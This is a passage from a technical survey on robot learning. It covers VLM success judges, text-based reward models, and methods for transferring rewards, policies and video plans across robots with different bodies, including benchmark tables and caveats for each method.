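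*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to classify a real robot's attempts as successes or failures. When the VLM answered only yes or no, it passed 8 of 18 failed attempts and recognised 15 of 22 successful ones. Counting an attempt as a success only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 cut false positives substantially.

A score threshold can't separate successes from failures that score just as high. In one set of CriticHack attempts, Robometer's success detector labeled 89% of the failures involving the wrong drawer as successes, but only 73% of the actual successes. Raising its threshold could easily exclude more successes than failures.

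Guo and colleagues also retrained their judge, a VLM, on the robot's own behaviour. They had the robot make 50 attempts in each of five task categories, had people label the outcomes, and trained the VLM on these labels. The VLM then selected successful attempts from videos generated by a learned simulator, and the robot's policy learned to imitate them. After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only its real successes. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the better judge.

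The learned simulator gives clearer evidence for training on a robot's own attempts. When it was trained only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. After it was also trained on the robot's attempts, it made this mistake only once.

Retraining the reward model once may not be enough, because the policy keeps changing. *CoRe* (2026), which studies video generators, argues that a fixed reward model is not trained for the new situations that optimisation creates, so it retrains the model continually on the generator's latest output. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct flawed rewards. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, a corrected reward worked at first, but performance got worse when a new policy trained on it for much longer. For a robot, people would need to label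 a fresh sample of attempts from time to time, which is still much less work than judging every attempt.

### When the instruction leaves something out

A judge can correctly decide that a robot followed its instruction even when the robot did something nobody wanted. Guo and colleagues told their robot to transfer some peanuts to a bowl. Their written success criteria also required most of the peanuts to land in the bowl instead of spilling, which the instruction didn't mention. A judge given only the instruction could reasonably reward a robot that got a few peanuts into the bowl and scattered the rest.

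In a similar case in CriticHack, some attempts counted as successes because they opened the middle drawer as instructed, even though they also opened the upper one. Training with Robometer raised the share of such attempts by about 5 percentage points. Training with the simulator's perfectly accurate measure of completion raised it by about 3 points, because that measure did not penalize opening another drawer. SayCan's raters could have marked such attempts as undesirable.

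A developer can distinguish the two problems by showing a careful person the video and the exact instruction. If that person rejects an attempt that the judge passed, the judge made a mistake, and better training data or a stricter threshold might help. If the person also passes the attempt, the instruction needs another condition.

Memmel and colleagues try to address both problems with a written description and an explicit definition of success. They found that VLMs tend to assume the robot is doing what it was told. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, it wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. Their method, D&A, therefore first has a VLM describe the video using a list of objects, without seeing the instruction. A separate step receives the description and the instruction, writes down what the finished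 scene should look like and scores each moment against that. When a real robot had to pick up a toy ice cream cone, TOPReward also gave high rewards for picking up a banana, and training with D&A worked much better than training with TOPReward.

The model still defines success by interpreting a short instruction. It may correctly count peanuts on the table as a failure, but it can't determine from the instruction how far a particular user needs the drawer open.

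## Why a text reward does not carry a skill from one robot to another

If a team trains an arm to open drawers and later buys a different robot, it can keep the instruction "open the drawer" and probably the reward model too. But it can't simply copy the trained policy, because the policy outputs commands for the old arm. Even with a perfect reward, the new robot has to learn which of its own commands open the drawer.

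### What two robots can share

Most learned text rewards take only images and an instruction ℓ as input, written R(image, ℓ). In principle, two robots can use the same reward, because whether a drawer is open doesn't depend on which robot opened it. Reward code is harder to share because it depends on variables that another simulator or robot may name differently or not measure.

A value function can't be shared so easily. If the reward depends on the next state s′, it has the form

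Q(s, a, ℓ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′, ℓ) + γV(s′, ℓ)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Only R is independent of the robot. The action a is a command in one robot's format, P describes what that command does when that robot carries it out, and V depends on what the robot can do afterwards.

V(s, ℓ) is harder to share between robots than the reward because it depends on what each robot can do, even though it takes no action as input. With a sparse reward and no discounting, V is the probability of success. If two robots get the same instruction and reward for opening a drawer two metres away, an arm bolted to a table has a value of 0 because it can't reach the drawer, while a robot on wheels might have a value of 0.8.

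A policy π(a | s, ℓ) depends on the robot even more directly, since it outputs the robot's commands.

Progress scores fall somewhere between a reward and a value function. Driving up to a cabinet is progress for a robot on wheels, but a reward model trained only on data from fixed arms has no examples of driving.

### Three mismatches at one handle

A robot's embodiment is its physical form, with its sensors, joints, gripper and control system. A fixed arm and a mobile manipulator, which is an arm on a wheeled base, can both grip the handle of the same drawer but take different commands from there. The fixed arm takes seven numbers per command: three for a small movement of the hand, three for a small rotation and one for the gripper. The mobile manipulator takes ten, because it also needs two for the base's movement and one for its heading.

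| Mismatch | Fixed arm | Mobile manipulator | Result if the policy is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different lengths | 7 numbers | 10 numbers | Nothing controls the base |
| Same number, different meaning | −0.02 moves the hand back 2 cm | −0.02 moves the hand back at 2 cm per second | At ten commands a second, the drawer opens 2 mm per command |
| Same command, different effect | Moving the hand back 2 cm opens the drawer 2 cm | The pull also rolls the base 1 cm towards the cabinet | The drawer opens only 1 cm |

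If two robots' commands or state readings differ in length, the software usually stops with an error. A difference in what the numbers mean can go unnoticed, and it can occur even between arms of the same make. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation*, trained one policy on several robots, including a simulated and a real Franka arm. The simulated arm takes seven numbers that move its hand, while the real one takes eight that set its joints and gripper. Both arms report their state as eight numbers, but these are hand readings for one arm and joint readings for the other.

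Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, had to reconcile several such conventions before training on four collections of robot recordings. They converted hand movements to speeds, because 2 cm per frame means 10 cm per second at 5 frames a second but 30 cm at 15. They also rescaled gripper readings to run from 0 to 1. Joint angles wrap around, so 179° and −179° are numerically 358° apart but physically only 2° apart. Accounting for this wraparound raised success on a simulated two-armed benchmark from 75.5% to 80.5%.

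The third mismatch, in the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), remains even when the units match. In the drawer example, both robots can receive the same command, in centimetres and along the same axis, and still open the drawer by different amounts. A robot can learn its transition probabilities only from recordings of its own movements, from an accurate simulation or by practising.

States can differ between robots too. One robot may have a camera on its head and another on its wrist, and a robot with seven joints has one more angle to report than a robot with six. A mobile manipulator also has to track the position of its base, while a fixed arm does not.

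### Does the reward still work when the body changes?

A reward model receives images of the robot, though not the robot's commands. If the model has learned to treat a drawer as open when a particular white arm has moved back from it, the model may fail with a black arm.

Liu, Du and colleagues tested this in *RoboValue* (October 2026) by having different robots perform the same tasks. Their benchmark has 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots, with 2,792 test recordings. In simulation, a pair of UR5e arms replaces the standard robot, an ARX. In the real world, an ARX replaces the standard robot, AgiBot's Genie02. People steered the robots through good attempts, failed attempts and attempts to recover from mistakes. The paper calls the tested models "value models", but they score images against an instruction, much like the progress reward models already described.

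Four of the tests are especially relevant here:

- The outcome test pairs a successful attempt with a failed one and checks whether the success gets a higher final score. Ties count as errors.
- The instruction test shows a successful attempt and checks whether the correct instruction gets a larger rise in score than four altered ones, which change the object, the action, the placement or another requirement.
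- The reversal test plays a recording forwards and then backwards. A good model's score should rise and then fall.
- The memory test uses long tasks in which the scene looks similar at different stages. For example, a closed drawer looks the same after a robot has put one can inside as after it has put in two.

The outcome and instruction scores are percentages, and the other two are rank correlations multiplied by 100. Each cell lists the score for the standard robot first, then the score for the replacement.

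| Model | Outcome | Instruction | Reversal | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90 → 92 | 70 → 68 | 83 → 85 | 91 → 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 → 90 | 47 → 38 | 96 → 96 | 90 → 78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89 → 89 | 50 → 47 | 89 → 88 | 52 → 40 |
| Robometer | 81 → 85 | 29 → 29 | 89 → 90 | 2 → −8 |
| TOPReward, 8B | 67 → 74 | 31 → 25 | 39 → 43 | 39 → 81 |
| ProcVLM, one demonstration | 83 → 84 | 51 → 45 | 91 → 86 | 24 → 15 |

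Outcome scores barely fell for any of these models. Flora, a reward model trained to grade partly completed tasks, also kept most of its ability to tell instructions apart. But the three models with the best outcome scores each lost 9 to 12 points on the memory test. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising success transfers more easily than keeping track of what the robot has already done. A likely reason is that the final state of the objects looks much the same with any robot, while following the steps depends more on interpreting the robot's movements.

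TOPReward's large gain on the memory test probably doesn't reflect better memory. Its low reversal score shows that its output tends to rise even when the recording runs backwards, and a score that rises with time does well on the memory test. The two robots' recordings also show different attempts, so small changes in either direction mean little.

Most of these models received no examples of either robot from the benchmark, so the replacement robot wasn't necessarily less familiar to them than the standard one. ProcVLM's results are a clearer test of transfer because its training included one demonstration of each task by the standard robot. With the replacement, it did worse on everything except judging outcomes.

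The wording of the instruction can cause more errors than the robot's body. The newest 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine, which compares an attempt with a demonstration, ranked outcomes correctly in about 86% of pairs with either robot but passed the instruction test in only 1% to 3% of cases. It could judge a new robot's attempt at the demonstrated task, but its score would hardly change if the instruction named a different object.

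No robot learned from these scores, and every robot had two arms with grippers. The human operators also wouldn't have produced all the odd failures that occur during a robot's training. So RoboValue gives good evidence that a reward can carry over to a new robot, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the right behaviour from that reward. Robometer's earlier results were also uneven on robots that weren't in its training data.

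### Gato, Open X-Embodiment and mixed-robot training

Researchers tried to share policies between robots long before they tried to share learned rewards. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network that used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato turned words, image patches and robot commands into one sequence of tokens. A robot with more joints needed more tokens per command, so commands for different robots no longer had to be the same length.

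Gato showed that a single network can store behaviour for very different bodies. It learned by imitating recordings, some of which came from the arm used in its real-world block-stacking tests. These tests therefore didn't show that one arm could use a skill recorded only on another.

The Open X-Embodiment collaboration provided better evidence in 2023. It pooled recordings from many laboratories and trained its RT-X policies on data from nine robot arms. The policies controlled every arm with the same type of command, seven numbers for the hand and gripper. The smaller policy, RT-1-X, succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods developed by laboratories with little data. Where a robot already had a large dataset, RT-1-X didn't beat a policy trained on that robot's data alone, but the much larger RT-2-X did.

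RT-2-X also gave Google's robot some skills that appeared only in recordings of another arm, the WidowX. On tests of such skills, it succeeded about three times as often as the earlier RT-2, and much of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the WidowX data. So skills can transfer between robots when both appear in training, but the collaboration didn't test robots that were absent from it. It also left the coordinate systems unaligned, and some robots used the seven numbers for positions while others used them for speeds. The network had to infer from the images what the numbers meant for each robot.

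### Separate outputs, padding and slots

One way to avoid these conflicts is to give each robot its own output head, meaning its own final layers, and share the rest of the network. The fixed arm's head outputs seven numbers and the mobile manipulator's outputs ten. This prevents wrong matches, but the heads can't share what the robots have in common. Both robots close their grippers on the handle, yet each head has to learn the gripper command from its own robot's data, and a new robot starts with an untrained head.

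Zero-padding uses a single head and fills the shorter commands with zeros. The fixed arm's seven numbers become ten, with three zeros at the end. If training treats these zeros as real commands, the network learns from the fixed arm's recordings that the base should stay still. The usual solution is to mask the padded numbers out of the training loss.

A mask doesn't help when the remaining numbers mean different things on different robots. If one arm has six joints and another has seven, the seventh number may be a gripper command for the first and a joint angle for the second. A fixed layout instead reserves certain positions for each part of the body. Jing and colleagues use 37 positions, including seven for each arm, six for each hand and three for the waist. Their simulated arm fills seven positions and a humanoid fills 29.

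Even these slots don't have completely fixed meanings. The simulated arm puts its gripper command in the last position of the right-arm slot, while the humanoid's hand commands go elsewhere. The real Franka has its own slot, so it shares no outputs with the simulated Franka. Jing and colleagues therefore also give the network learned tokens that identify the dataset. Training the action-producing part of the policy on recorded movements alone, before adding images and instructions, raised the real arm's average success from 35% to 61%. But the arm had 50 demonstrations of each task, so no skill came entirely from another robot.

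VLAct, the policy model in Yang and colleagues' study, shares numbers across robots only when they mean the same thing. Gripper commands use the same positions across robots, while movements of different kinds of arm use separate ones. A recording of the fixed arm closing its gripper on a handle would therefore also help train the mobile manipulator's gripper command, but not its arm movements.

Yang and colleagues trained VLAct on a single Franka arm and a two-armed AgileX robot, then adapted it to a simulated GR-1 humanoid that it had never encountered. With all the humanoid's demonstrations, it succeeded in 54.0% of trials, compared with 48.8% for a similar policy without the robot pretraining. With 20% of the demonstrations, it reached 49.5%. Besides partial sharing, VLAct also differed in keeping part of its original vision-language model fixed and training with several kinds of output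 head. It still received a new output head and demonstrations for the humanoid.

### Describing movement from the camera's point of view

Another option is to predict a movement that every robot can make, then convert it into commands. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy called UCAG-P, which predicts how two points, the wrist and the centre of the grasp, will move in the camera's coordinates. For a person's hand, the centre of the grasp is halfway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, so videos of people can supply training data too.

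A second network, the translator, turns this movement into commands. It needs to know where the camera is relative to the robot, the robot's current state and its Jacobian J, a matrix that relates small joint movements Δq to the resulting hand movement Δx:

Δx ≈ J Δq

If turning one joint by 0.1 radians moves the hand back by 2 cm, the corresponding entry of J is −0.2 metres per radian. Another arm's J has different entries, so that arm needs different joint movements to pull the drawer the same distance. The translator writes its commands into 80 slots, ten of them for a mobile base. None of the three main simulated benchmarks used the base slots, so they provide little evidence about how well the translator works on a robot that has to drive while it pulls.

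UCAG-P learned from 6,374 hours of recordings, 2,340 of which showed people. On a real Piper robot, it picked up bread in 60% of 20 trials after training on human hand demonstrations, while the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ succeeded in 20%. With robot demonstrations, it opened a drawer in 90% of trials, compared with 85% for π₀.₅, a difference of one trial.

The most direct test of transfer was less successful. UCAG-P completed about 89% of simulated tasks with a two-armed ALOHA robot. Xu and colleagues then switched to an ARX robot without retraining the policy. They kept the scenes and camera positions the same and aligned the hands' starting positions, but success fell to 35%. Describing the movement in a common way helped the policy complete some tasks on the new robot, but it left a large gap between the two robots' success rates.

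### Latent actions and a test with swapped tasks

The common description of a movement can also be learned. A latent action is a learned code for the change between two observations, and it isn't tied to any robot's command format. The usual method trains two networks together. With xₜ for the observation at time t and x̂ₜ₊₁ for a prediction of the next one, they compute

zₜ = IDM(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = FDM(xₜ, zₜ)

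An inverse dynamics model infers an action from what changed and represents it as a code z. A forward dynamics model then uses the code to predict the next observation. It can predict well only if the code carries information about the movement, such as the hand pulling back. A policy can then learn to predict codes, and a small decoder for each robot turns them into commands.

*Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this transfers skills. In simulation, a two-armed Aloha robot demonstrated three short tasks, such as pressing a stapler, and a pair of Franka arms demonstrated three others, such as turning a switch. One policy learned from all the demonstrations. Each robot then attempted the three tasks that only the other had demonstrated.

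Without further guidance, the code for "pull back" may differ between the two robots because they look different. The researchers therefore added a loss that compares pairs of recorded movements i and j:

L = Σ [sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) − sim(aᵢ, aⱼ)]²

Here sim is the cosine similarity, a stands for a short sequence of actual movements, and the sum runs over different pairs. If both robots pull their hands back in the same way, the movements have a similarity near 1, so training makes their codes more similar. The codes don't have to contain either robot's joint commands.

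The table gives success rates from 300 attempts per cell, all with the same policy network.

| What the policy predicts | Tasks the robot demonstrated | Tasks only the other robot demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands, padded to 16 numbers | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Hand movements | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Latent actions learned from video alone | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Latent actions also trained to predict joint commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
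| Latent actions with similar joint movements matched within each robot | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Latent actions with similar hand movements matched across robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |

Training the codes to predict joint commands helped each robot with its own tasks but not with the other's, perhaps because the codes then contain more details specific to one robot. Matching hand movements worked much better, but predicting them directly did not. A related method that pulls similar movements together reached 63.3%, so the exact formula matters less than comparing movements in a form that both robots share.

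The decoders still needed each robot's own commands. When Alvarez and colleagues cut the labelled data for both the similarity loss and the decoders to 10%, success on the other robot's tasks fell to 31.0%. When they cut only the similarity loss's data to 10%, success was 65.7%.

The policy did not transfer to a third robot, which had two UR5 arms. The researchers trained a decoder on 50 demonstrations of each task by this robot but left the policy unchanged. In a small test, replaying decoded recordings of the robot worked about as well as it had for the first two. But when the policy controlled the robot, it failed in all 300 attempts. It may have failed because the arms in its images were unfamiliar, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Adding wrist cameras to the latent-action model also lowered transfer between the original two robots, from 61.3% to 46.0%.

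### Does adding more robots help?

In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (October 2026), Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues used latent actions for a different purpose, to train a world model, which is a network that predicts what the camera will show after an action. They trained it on 50,000 recordings each of human hands, an AgiBot humanoid and a Franka arm. One version learned latent actions from pairs of images, with an extra loss that kept those actions related to the recorded movements. The other encoded the recorded movements explicitly, with a separate encoder for each body.

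Both versions then had to adapt to a new simulated robot with two Franka arms and many-jointed Allegro hands. The robot's task was to pick up an object from a kitchen counter and put it back. A VLA proposed 500 sequences of commands, the world model predicted the result of each, and a program chose the three whose predicted results were closest to an image of the next goal. The robot carried out the average of those three sequences.

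| How the robot chose its commands | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average of all the VLA's proposals | 17% |
| World model trained only on the new robot | 18% |
| World model with explicit actions | 15% |
| World model with latent actions | 22% |

The often-quoted gain of 46.7% is a relative increase, from 15% to 22%, or seven percentage points. The method that scored 15% did slightly worse than using no world model. On another set of simulated tasks, where the new robot differed from a familiar one mainly in its gripper, latent actions raised success from 82.4% to 92.0%.

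Adding robots also affected the two versions differently. As Huang and colleagues went from human hands alone to hands and one robot, and then to all three bodies, the version with latent actions got better at the new robot's task, while the version with explicit actions got worse. Each added body also added data, so they compared two bodies with three while keeping the number of recordings fixed, and the trends were again opposite. More recordings of the same bodies did help the explicit version, which suggests that the problem was the mixture of action formats rather than the amount of data.

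This is useful evidence, but it covers only three bodies, one of them human, and success on the hand task remained low. It is also unclear how independent of the body the codes became. When Huang and colleagues plotted them, the codes for the three bodies overlapped, while the explicit ones formed separate groups. But in Alvarez and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier could identify the robot from any set of latent actions with 100% accuracy. Because each robot had demonstrated different tasks, the classifier may have recognised the task instead.

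### What the new robot still has to provide

No remedy lets a team plug in a new robot and expect it to open the drawer as reliably as the old one.

| What is shared | What the new robot still needs |
|---|---|
| Text reward | Practice, or demonstrations to start from, and some attempts checked by people |
| Network with separate output heads | A new head and demonstrations with recorded commands |
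| Padded or slotted commands | A conversion into the shared layout and usually demonstrations |
| Partly shared commands (VLAct) | A new head and demonstrations, though fewer may be enough |
| Movement in camera coordinates (UCAG-P) | Camera calibration, a model of its joints and probably further training |
| Policy with latent actions | Recorded commands to train a decoder, and probably training with images of the new robot |
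| World model with latent actions | Recorded commands and a source of possible actions |

Some of these requirements are large. Huang and colleagues adapted their world model with 7,265 simulated recordings of the new robot, all with commands. The VLA that proposed the actions had already learned from the same robot, and the goal images for each test episode came from a demonstration.

### Could scale solve the problem?

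Larger datasets may improve transfer, since large models have learned to combine other kinds of varied data well. A network trained on enough robots might recognise a robot's body from the camera image, infer how its commands work and adapt to a new one from a few examples. RT-2-X transferred skills that the earlier RT-2 lacked, and VLAct matched a policy trained on all of the humanoid's demonstrations while using only a fifth of them. Adding 20,000 recordings made with hand-held grippers also raised VLAct's score on a simulated benchmark slightly, from 82.6% to 83.7%. Alvarez and colleagues expect that enough data would close the gap between ordinary commands and their latent actions, though this would take a lot of computing.

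Scale alone may not be enough, because more data can also add more conflicts. Huang and colleagues' explicit version got worse as they added robot bodies. UCAG-P had thousands of hours of data and a carefully designed common format, but its success rate fell by more than half when the robot changed. The complete failure with the UR5 is weaker evidence because that policy, although it started from a pretrained version of π₀, learned to predict latent actions from demonstrations by only two robots.

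In the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (November 2026), Ye, Fu and colleagues list aligning actions across robots as one of six open challenges. They converted more than 10,000 hours of recordings into a common file format, but stress that a shared format doesn't make the actions equivalent.

Training at larger scale will probably reduce how much data a new robot needs, but it can't remove the need. If a robot's controls are undocumented, nobody can tell from recordings of other robots, however many there are, whether a command of −0.02 means 2 cm or 2 cm per second. The robot could find out by making a few small movements and observing the result. To learn how far its base rolls when it pulls on a stiff drawer, it needs some practice pulling the handle, or a simulator that models the wheels and the drawer accurately.

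## Video as a common format for tasks with different states and actions

A policy outputs commands in one robot's format, so a new robot needs recordings or practice of its own. Camera images have the same format whatever robot is in them, and a video of an arm opening a drawer contains no commands. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang et al., 2023) introduces UniPi, a system built on this idea. Given a camera image and a sentence describing a task, UniPi generates a short video of a robot carrying out the task, then infers the commands that would reproduce the video. Nobody designs a reward, because the sentence determines what the video should show.

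### Frames and sentences in place of states and rewards

Du and colleagues see three obstacles to sharing skills in an ordinary Markov decision process. Environments have different kinds of state, every task needs a numerical reward, and the transition probabilities depend on the robot. They propose a "unified predictive decision process" instead:

G = ⟨X, C, H, ρ⟩

X is the set of possible images, C is the set of task descriptions, and the horizon H is the number of steps to plan. The video generator ρ takes the first image x₀ and a description c, and gives a probability distribution over the next H images:

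ρ(x₁, …, x_H | x₀, c)

A separate policy then turns the finished video into H actions.

| | Markov decision process | Unified predictive decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | State s, in one robot's format | Image x |
| Task | Reward R | Description c |
| Prediction | Transition probabilities P | Video generator ρ |
| Input to the policy | Current state | Whole video and the description |

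Unlike the transition probabilities P, which give the result of any action, good or bad, the generator ρ takes no action as input and gives the images that would follow if someone did the task properly. It can only learn this from videos of people or robots doing tasks properly, so someone still has to decide what counts as success when collecting them. In UniPi's simulated experiments, a scripted program that could already solve the training tasks produced the videos. Training on such videos is a form of imitation learning, and it avoids reward design in the same way that behavioural cloning does.

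Du and colleagues concede that their approach needs videos with task descriptions, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require, and that the better choice depends on the available data. A team with a good simulator and a reliable success check, but no demonstrations, would probably do better with a reward.

### From one instruction to joint commands

In the first simulated test, the instruction might be to put a red block to the right of a cyan block. The blocks start out white, so the robot must first place one in a bowl that colours it. UniPi works as follows:

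1. T5-XXL, a pretrained language model, turns the instruction into vectors.
2. A video diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, using the vectors and the first camera image as guides. This produces a rough plan of 10 frames, each 64 by 48 pixels.
3. A second diffusion model refines the plan to 20 frames.
4. An inverse dynamics model, which is a small image network, estimates the robot's command for each step. The command has seven numbers, six for the joints and one that switches contact on or off.
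5. The simulated arm moves to each set of joint positions in turn.

UniPi's video model receives the first image alongside every frame it generates. UniPi succeeded on 13% of simple placement instructions without this image or the refinement step, 52% with the image but no refinement, and 59% with both.

LOReL also planned with a video model, but it started with many command sequences and predicted the result of each. UniPi generates the result first and then finds commands to produce it. It carries out the whole plan without taking another picture, so it can't react if a block slips.

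### 200,000 videos for each simulated suite

| Experiment | Data for the video model | Data for the inverse dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring and arranging blocks | 200,000 scripted videos | Commands for 20,000 videos |
| CLIPort, a set of tabletop tasks | 200,000 scripted videos | Commands for 200,000 videos |
| Real-robot videos | 14 million video-text pairs, 60 million image-text pairs and the LAION-400M image-text dataset, then 80% of 7,200 robot videos | None |

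Scripts can produce simulated videos with little effort, but recording 200,000 real demonstrations at the pace of SayCan's operators would take more than two and a half years. The web data contains no robot commands, so it helps only with the video model.

### Results on new tasks

On the block instructions, UniPi did about as well with new combinations of words as with familiar ones. It succeeded on 60% of new placement instructions and 46% of new instructions about how to arrange blocks. No baseline exceeded 14% on either.

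Du and colleagues then trained on a set of CLIPort tasks and tested on three others. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2024) reproduced UniPi on the same three tasks and compared it with their own method, *ARDuP*, which first generates an image of the object the robot should move, then uses that image to guide the video. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Put blocks in bowls | Pack objects | Pack pairs of boxes |
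|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three imitation policies on each task | 9.8% | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| Diffusion model that generates joint commands | 14.8% | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| UniPi, original | 51.6% | 75.5% | 45.7% |
| UniPi, reproduced | 65.4% | 51.8% | 30.9% |
| ARDuP without the object image | 83.4% | 67.7% | 38.0% |
| ARDuP | 86.7% | 69.0% | 46.6% |

The model in the second row is the fairest comparison for the video idea, because it also uses diffusion but generates commands instead of images. UniPi beats it by a wide margin on every task. The three test tasks are new only in a narrow sense, though, because they mainly change the colours or objects from the training tasks, which included putting blocks in bowls, packing objects and packing pairs of boxes. The reproduction's scores also differ from the original's by 14 to 24 points, some higher and some lower. Huang and colleagues say differences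 in training data could be responsible.

They also found that, when asked for a white block, a video model without the object image showed the robot picking up a purple one, which turned white in later frames. The final picture matches the instruction, but no robot could carry out the plan. When the researchers supplied the correct object image, success rose to 100%, 92% and 63%, so choosing the wrong object probably accounts for many of ARDuP's remaining failures.

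### The real-robot figures describe videos

UniPi's best-known real-world results are success rates of 72.6% without web pretraining and 77.1% with it. Both were measured on generated videos, without running a robot. The video model received images from Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings, and generated videos of 24 by 40 pixels. A trained classifier then judged from the last frame of each video whether the task had succeeded.

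This test is weak for the same reasons as any learned judge, and Du and colleagues don't report how often the classifier was wrong. A video in which a block changes colour halfway through could pass, since the classifier only receives the last frame. The figures are reasonable evidence that web videos help the model generate more plausible plans, but they don't show how often a real arm could follow those plans.

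The experiments also didn't test whether video can connect robots with different action spaces, as UniPi proposed. Both simulated suites used the same seven-number command, and the real-robot experiment used no commands. UniPi did show that planning in images can work well for one robot.

### What the video leaves to each robot

Suppose a fixed arm and a mobile manipulator both receive a video of a gripper pulling a drawer open by 2 cm. Each robot still needs an inverse dynamics model trained on recordings of how that robot's commands change the picture. These recordings can be easier to collect than demonstrations, because the robot doesn't have to do anything useful in them. But they must include the commands, and UniPi used at least 20,000 labelled videos for a simple simulated arm.

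A video also doesn't show how hard the gripper presses. A light grip and a firm one can look identical until the handle slips, so an inverse dynamics model can't be used to infer from those frames which grip the plan requires. UniPi's simulator avoided this problem by attaching the nearest block to the gripper when contact was switched on. Qwen (2026), which built a much larger video model for robots, says general video generators fail to model contact accurately.

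Qwen's remedy is more robot data and text far more detailed than "open the left drawer". It trained its Qwen-RobotWorld model on 8.6 million videos with descriptions, including recordings of more than 20 kinds of robot. A pipeline analyzes each action by goal, movement, speed, force and visible effect, then writes one description of 50 to 100 words and another of 15 to 30. The description of force is only a guess if nobody measured it.

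UniPi was also slow. Generating a highly realistic video could take a minute, so replanning after each of 20 actions could take 20 minutes. In early tests, a faster sampler cut the generation time by a factor of 16.

Newer systems have largely solved the problem of slow control. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, which predicts compressed images and infers actions from them. It prepares the next group of actions while the robot carries out the current one, then corrects its prediction when a new camera image arrives. It can run up to 225 commands per second. But it still pads its action format for different robots and uses separate action encoders and decoders for robots and human hands.

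### A shared planner can propose impossible moves

In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) trained one planner for several agents with different actions, which UniPi had not tested. They gave each agent its own inverse dynamics model. The agents move through BabyAI, a simple grid world, to reach an object named in the instruction. One can turn and step forward, another can't turn right, and others can move diagonally. The planner generates the next three states of the grid, not camera images.

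The training data came from six kinds of agent, and two more appeared only in testing. Without information about which agent it is planning for, the planner may generate a diagonal step for an agent that can't move diagonally. The inverse dynamics model then can't output a correct action, because none of the agent's actions leads to the next frame. Hoepner and colleagues therefore also tried giving the planner a list of the agent's available actions. The table shows success rates with other objects present as distractions.

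| How the planner learned | Six training agents | Two new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the agent's own small dataset | 63% | 65% |
| From all six training agents | 73% | 32% |
| From all six, with a list of available actions | 89% | 54% |
| From all six, planning two steps at a time | 89% | 92% |

Pooling the data clearly helped the agents that had contributed to it. For the new agents, the shared planner did worse than one trained on their own small dataset, even with the list of actions. Fine-tuning the shared planner on that dataset raised its success rate to 90%.

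Another solution, shown in the last row, is for the planner to specify only every second state and let each agent choose its own route there. The planner no longer proposes impossible moves, but each agent needs a policy for reaching nearby positions, which usually takes more data than an inverse dynamics model. This works well on a grid, where most agents can reach the same squares, but it wouldn't help a fixed arm if the plan involves a drawer two metres away.

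Training on more kinds of agent also helped. With 6,595 kinds but no more recordings in total, success on new agents reached 91% when the planner received the list of actions. The six original agents were apparently too few for the planner to learn what the list meant. Open X-Embodiment has 22 kinds of robot, which differ in far more ways than these agents do.

### Dream4ACT: joint angles drawn as pictures

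In *Dream4ACT*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the learned inverse dynamics model. Most robots come with a file, called a URDF, that describes their links and joints. A program can use this file to draw the robot at any set of joint angles. Dream4ACT represents each command as four such drawings, from virtual cameras at the front, top, left and right. The gripper changes from green when open to red when closed.

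A single video model learns to generate these drawings together with the ordinary camera images. A solver then recovers the commands by adjusting the joint angles until the robot described in the file matches the generated drawings in all four views. Robots with different numbers of joints can therefore share one video format, and none needs its own trained decoder.

Zhu and colleagues trained one model on five simulated two-armed robots and tested each robot on the same 31 tasks, with 1,550 trials per robot. They compared it with a variant that outputs joint commands padded to 16 numbers. The last two columns show how far off the recovered hand was when the solver received perfect drawings instead of generated ones.

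| Robot | Success with drawings | Success with joint numbers | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-Agilex | 82.2% | 35.2% | 1.4 mm | 1.6° |
| ARX-X5 | 81.2% | 37.3% | 1.2 mm | 2.0° |
| Franka-Panda | 63.5% | 24.3% | 4.1 mm | 9.5° |
| UR5-Xsg | 31.0% | 33.7% | 11.9 mm | 21.4° |

The fifth robot, a Piper, also succeeded in more than 81% of trials with the drawings. The method more than doubled the success rate on most robots, but the UR5 did slightly better with the joint numbers. That gap of under three points could easily be chance. It is harder to explain why the drawings didn't help on the UR5.

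Zhu and colleagues note that the simulated UR5 and Franka robots each consist of two single arms put together, which may make them harder to coordinate and control. They also mention the recovery errors, which seem to explain the UR5 results better. The variant with joint numbers did about as well on the UR5 as on the Aloha, although its success rates were low everywhere. If the simulated robot were the main problem, that variant should have done worse on the UR5 too. Even with perfect drawings, the recovered rotation of the hand was off by 21 degrees, which is enough to spoil many grasps.

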